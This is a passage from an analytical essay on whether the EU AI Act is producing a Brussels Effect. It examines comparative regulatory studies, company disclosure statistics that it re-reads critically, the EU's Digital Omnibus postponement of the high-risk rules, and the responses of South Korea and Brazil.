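The broadest study, by Schwab and colleagues, mapped rules on general-purpose AI in twenty places, including the EU, that have no developer of the most advanced models. It covered four areas: assessing severe risks, evaluating models, banning some uses, and reporting serious incidents. Sixteen places had provisions in at least three of these areas, but only 22% of all the provisions found were in binding law. None of the places outside the EU legally requires developers to evaluate their models.

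The EU's terms have therefore spread more widely than its obligations. Schwab and colleagues trace "general-purpose AI" as a regulatory concept to the AI Act, yet three-quarters of the binding instruments in their data do not define it. Precise definitions appear mostly in guidance and strategies, where they matter least. Virginia's vetoed bill likewise defined general-purpose models but attached no separate duties to them.

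The mapping records what rules each place has but not where their text came from, and some of the similarity could have come from the G7 or the international AI summits. It also concentrates on general-purpose models, so a country with strict rules for hiring software but none for these models would look weakly regulated.

Crum proposes experimentalist governance as an alternative to the Brussels Effect. In this theory, independent governments face the same uncertain problem, watch one another's efforts, and copy only what seems to suit them. The EU is one experimenter among many and should learn from the others too. South Korea and Brazil were selective. But governments in the theory also monitor results, and neither country could have done that with the EU's high-risk rules. They chose among the parts of a text, which takes much less evidence than choosing among policies that someone has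 tried. Crum presented his argument as a judgment about what was likely, because the Act was too new to test.

In Crum's summary, Marco Almada and Anca Radu worry that countries that copy the AI Act could get weaker protection of fundamental rights than they intended. They argue that the Act tries to protect these rights with the tools of product safety law, which were designed for hazards such as faulty machines. A developer can test whether a machine overheats, but a checklist is a poor way to judge whether a welfare system treats people with dignity.

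So far the country cases give this argument little support. Brazil's Senate adopted the Act's risk categories and added rights that the Act lacks. South Korea has weaker safeguards than the EU, but mostly because its legislators dropped parts of the Act. The danger seems more realistic for companies, which may treat an EU checklist as all they need to do.

### What company disclosures show

In July 2026 the Thomson Reuters Foundation published figures that seemed to confirm a Brussels Effect among companies. Hajdari's *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* reports that the data covered 2,973 companies and that 47% of those citing the AI Act were headquartered outside the EU. The Foundation called the effect "not yet broad-based" but "visible, significant".

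The 47% is a share of a share of a share:

- 13% of the 2,973 companies, or about 386, had a formal framework for governing AI.
- 53% of those, or about 205, referred to the AI Act.
- 47% of those, or about 96, had their headquarters outside the EU.

About 3% of the companies in the data were therefore non-EU companies that cited the Act. Roughly 34 of these (35%) were American, and over half of those were in information technology.

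The data do not support Hajdari's claim that nearly half of the companies citing the Act have no legal obligation to follow it. As the same article explains, the Act covers any organisation whose AI systems are used in the EU, wherever it has its headquarters. An American software company with German customers may therefore cite the Act because it has to comply, which in Greenleaf's terms is direct application of EU law rather than voluntary adoption.

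To find the de facto effect, researchers would have to compare how one company treats people in different markets. If a job applicant in Ohio gets the same notice and human review as an applicant in Munich, the company is applying the EU rule outside the EU. A sentence in an annual report can't establish whether that happens. The dataset combines public disclosures with companies' survey answers, according to Digital Watch's *Corporate AI governance gaps highlighted in UNESCO report*, so much of it records what companies chose to tell.

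Other figures suggest that practice lags well behind policy. Thomson Reuters reports that 72% of companies carry out no AI impact assessments and only 12.4% have a policy requiring a person to review individual AI decisions. Non-EU companies that cite the Act do better than EU companies on basics such as board oversight, but companies that mention a foreign law are probably more careful than average to begin with.

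*Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, an opinion article in The Brussels Times, argues that more companies will treat the Act as a global benchmark because running separate systems is complicated and the fines are high. This argument was more persuasive before July, when the EU postponed the high-risk rules that companies had expected to start in August 2026.

### The EU's own revision

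The Digital Omnibus moved the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for systems on the EU's list of uses, and to 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. It also simplified duties for smaller organisations and extended the bans to AI that makes child sexual abuse material or sexual deepfakes of people without their consent, as ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation* explains.

The late technical standards were real evidence for a delay, but only evidence about preparation. The European Commission was also under pressure. Crum reports that by August 2025, complaints from the Trump administration, European companies and European politicians had led it to consider pausing the Act. American pressure comes close to coercion, but European companies were asking for much the same thing, so it is hard to say how much difference the American pressure made. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and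 a Frozen Problem*, notes that talk of "simplification" and "competitiveness" surrounded the Omnibus. She has long thought the Act too demanding, and considers the changes "more cosmetic than real".

Late standards alone would explain the delay but not the lighter duties for small organisations, which concern about competitiveness explains better. Neither explains the new bans. The EU seems to have responded to both a practical problem and pressure, while still tightening the rules where the harm was obvious and few companies would defend it. Companies will still face much of the cost once the duties begin, which Song (2026), of the Korean news site Wikitree, cites as an estimated €29,300 a year for each high-risk system.

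If other countries were following the EU closely, they should have softened their rules too. South Korea did so in a way, and sooner than the EU. Its ministry is holding back most investigations and fines for at least a year from January 2026, except in cases such as loss of life or human rights violations. It also planned a task force from February to review possible changes to the act, according to Chambers. Korean officials could have known about the European Commission's own delay, which was proposed in November 2025, but they said they were giving companies time to prepare (Cooley 2026). In Brazil, domestic disputes explain the delay well enough without EU influence.

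A clearer sign of a reaction came on 30 November 2026, when speakers at an event held by a Korean association of internet companies urged the country to note the EU's loosening of its rules before adopting more EU-style digital rules (Park 2026, ZDNet Korea). They were discussing digital regulation in general, and the association's members would benefit from lighter rules. Still, this is the same kind of political learning that Colorado's troubles made possible in other American states.

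The postponement also means that South Korea's duties for high-impact AI took effect almost two years before the EU's first high-risk duties will. If the ministry begins to enforce them in 2027, Korean regulators may have the first evidence on whether companies comply and what it costs them, and EU officials will have several months to study it before their own rules apply.
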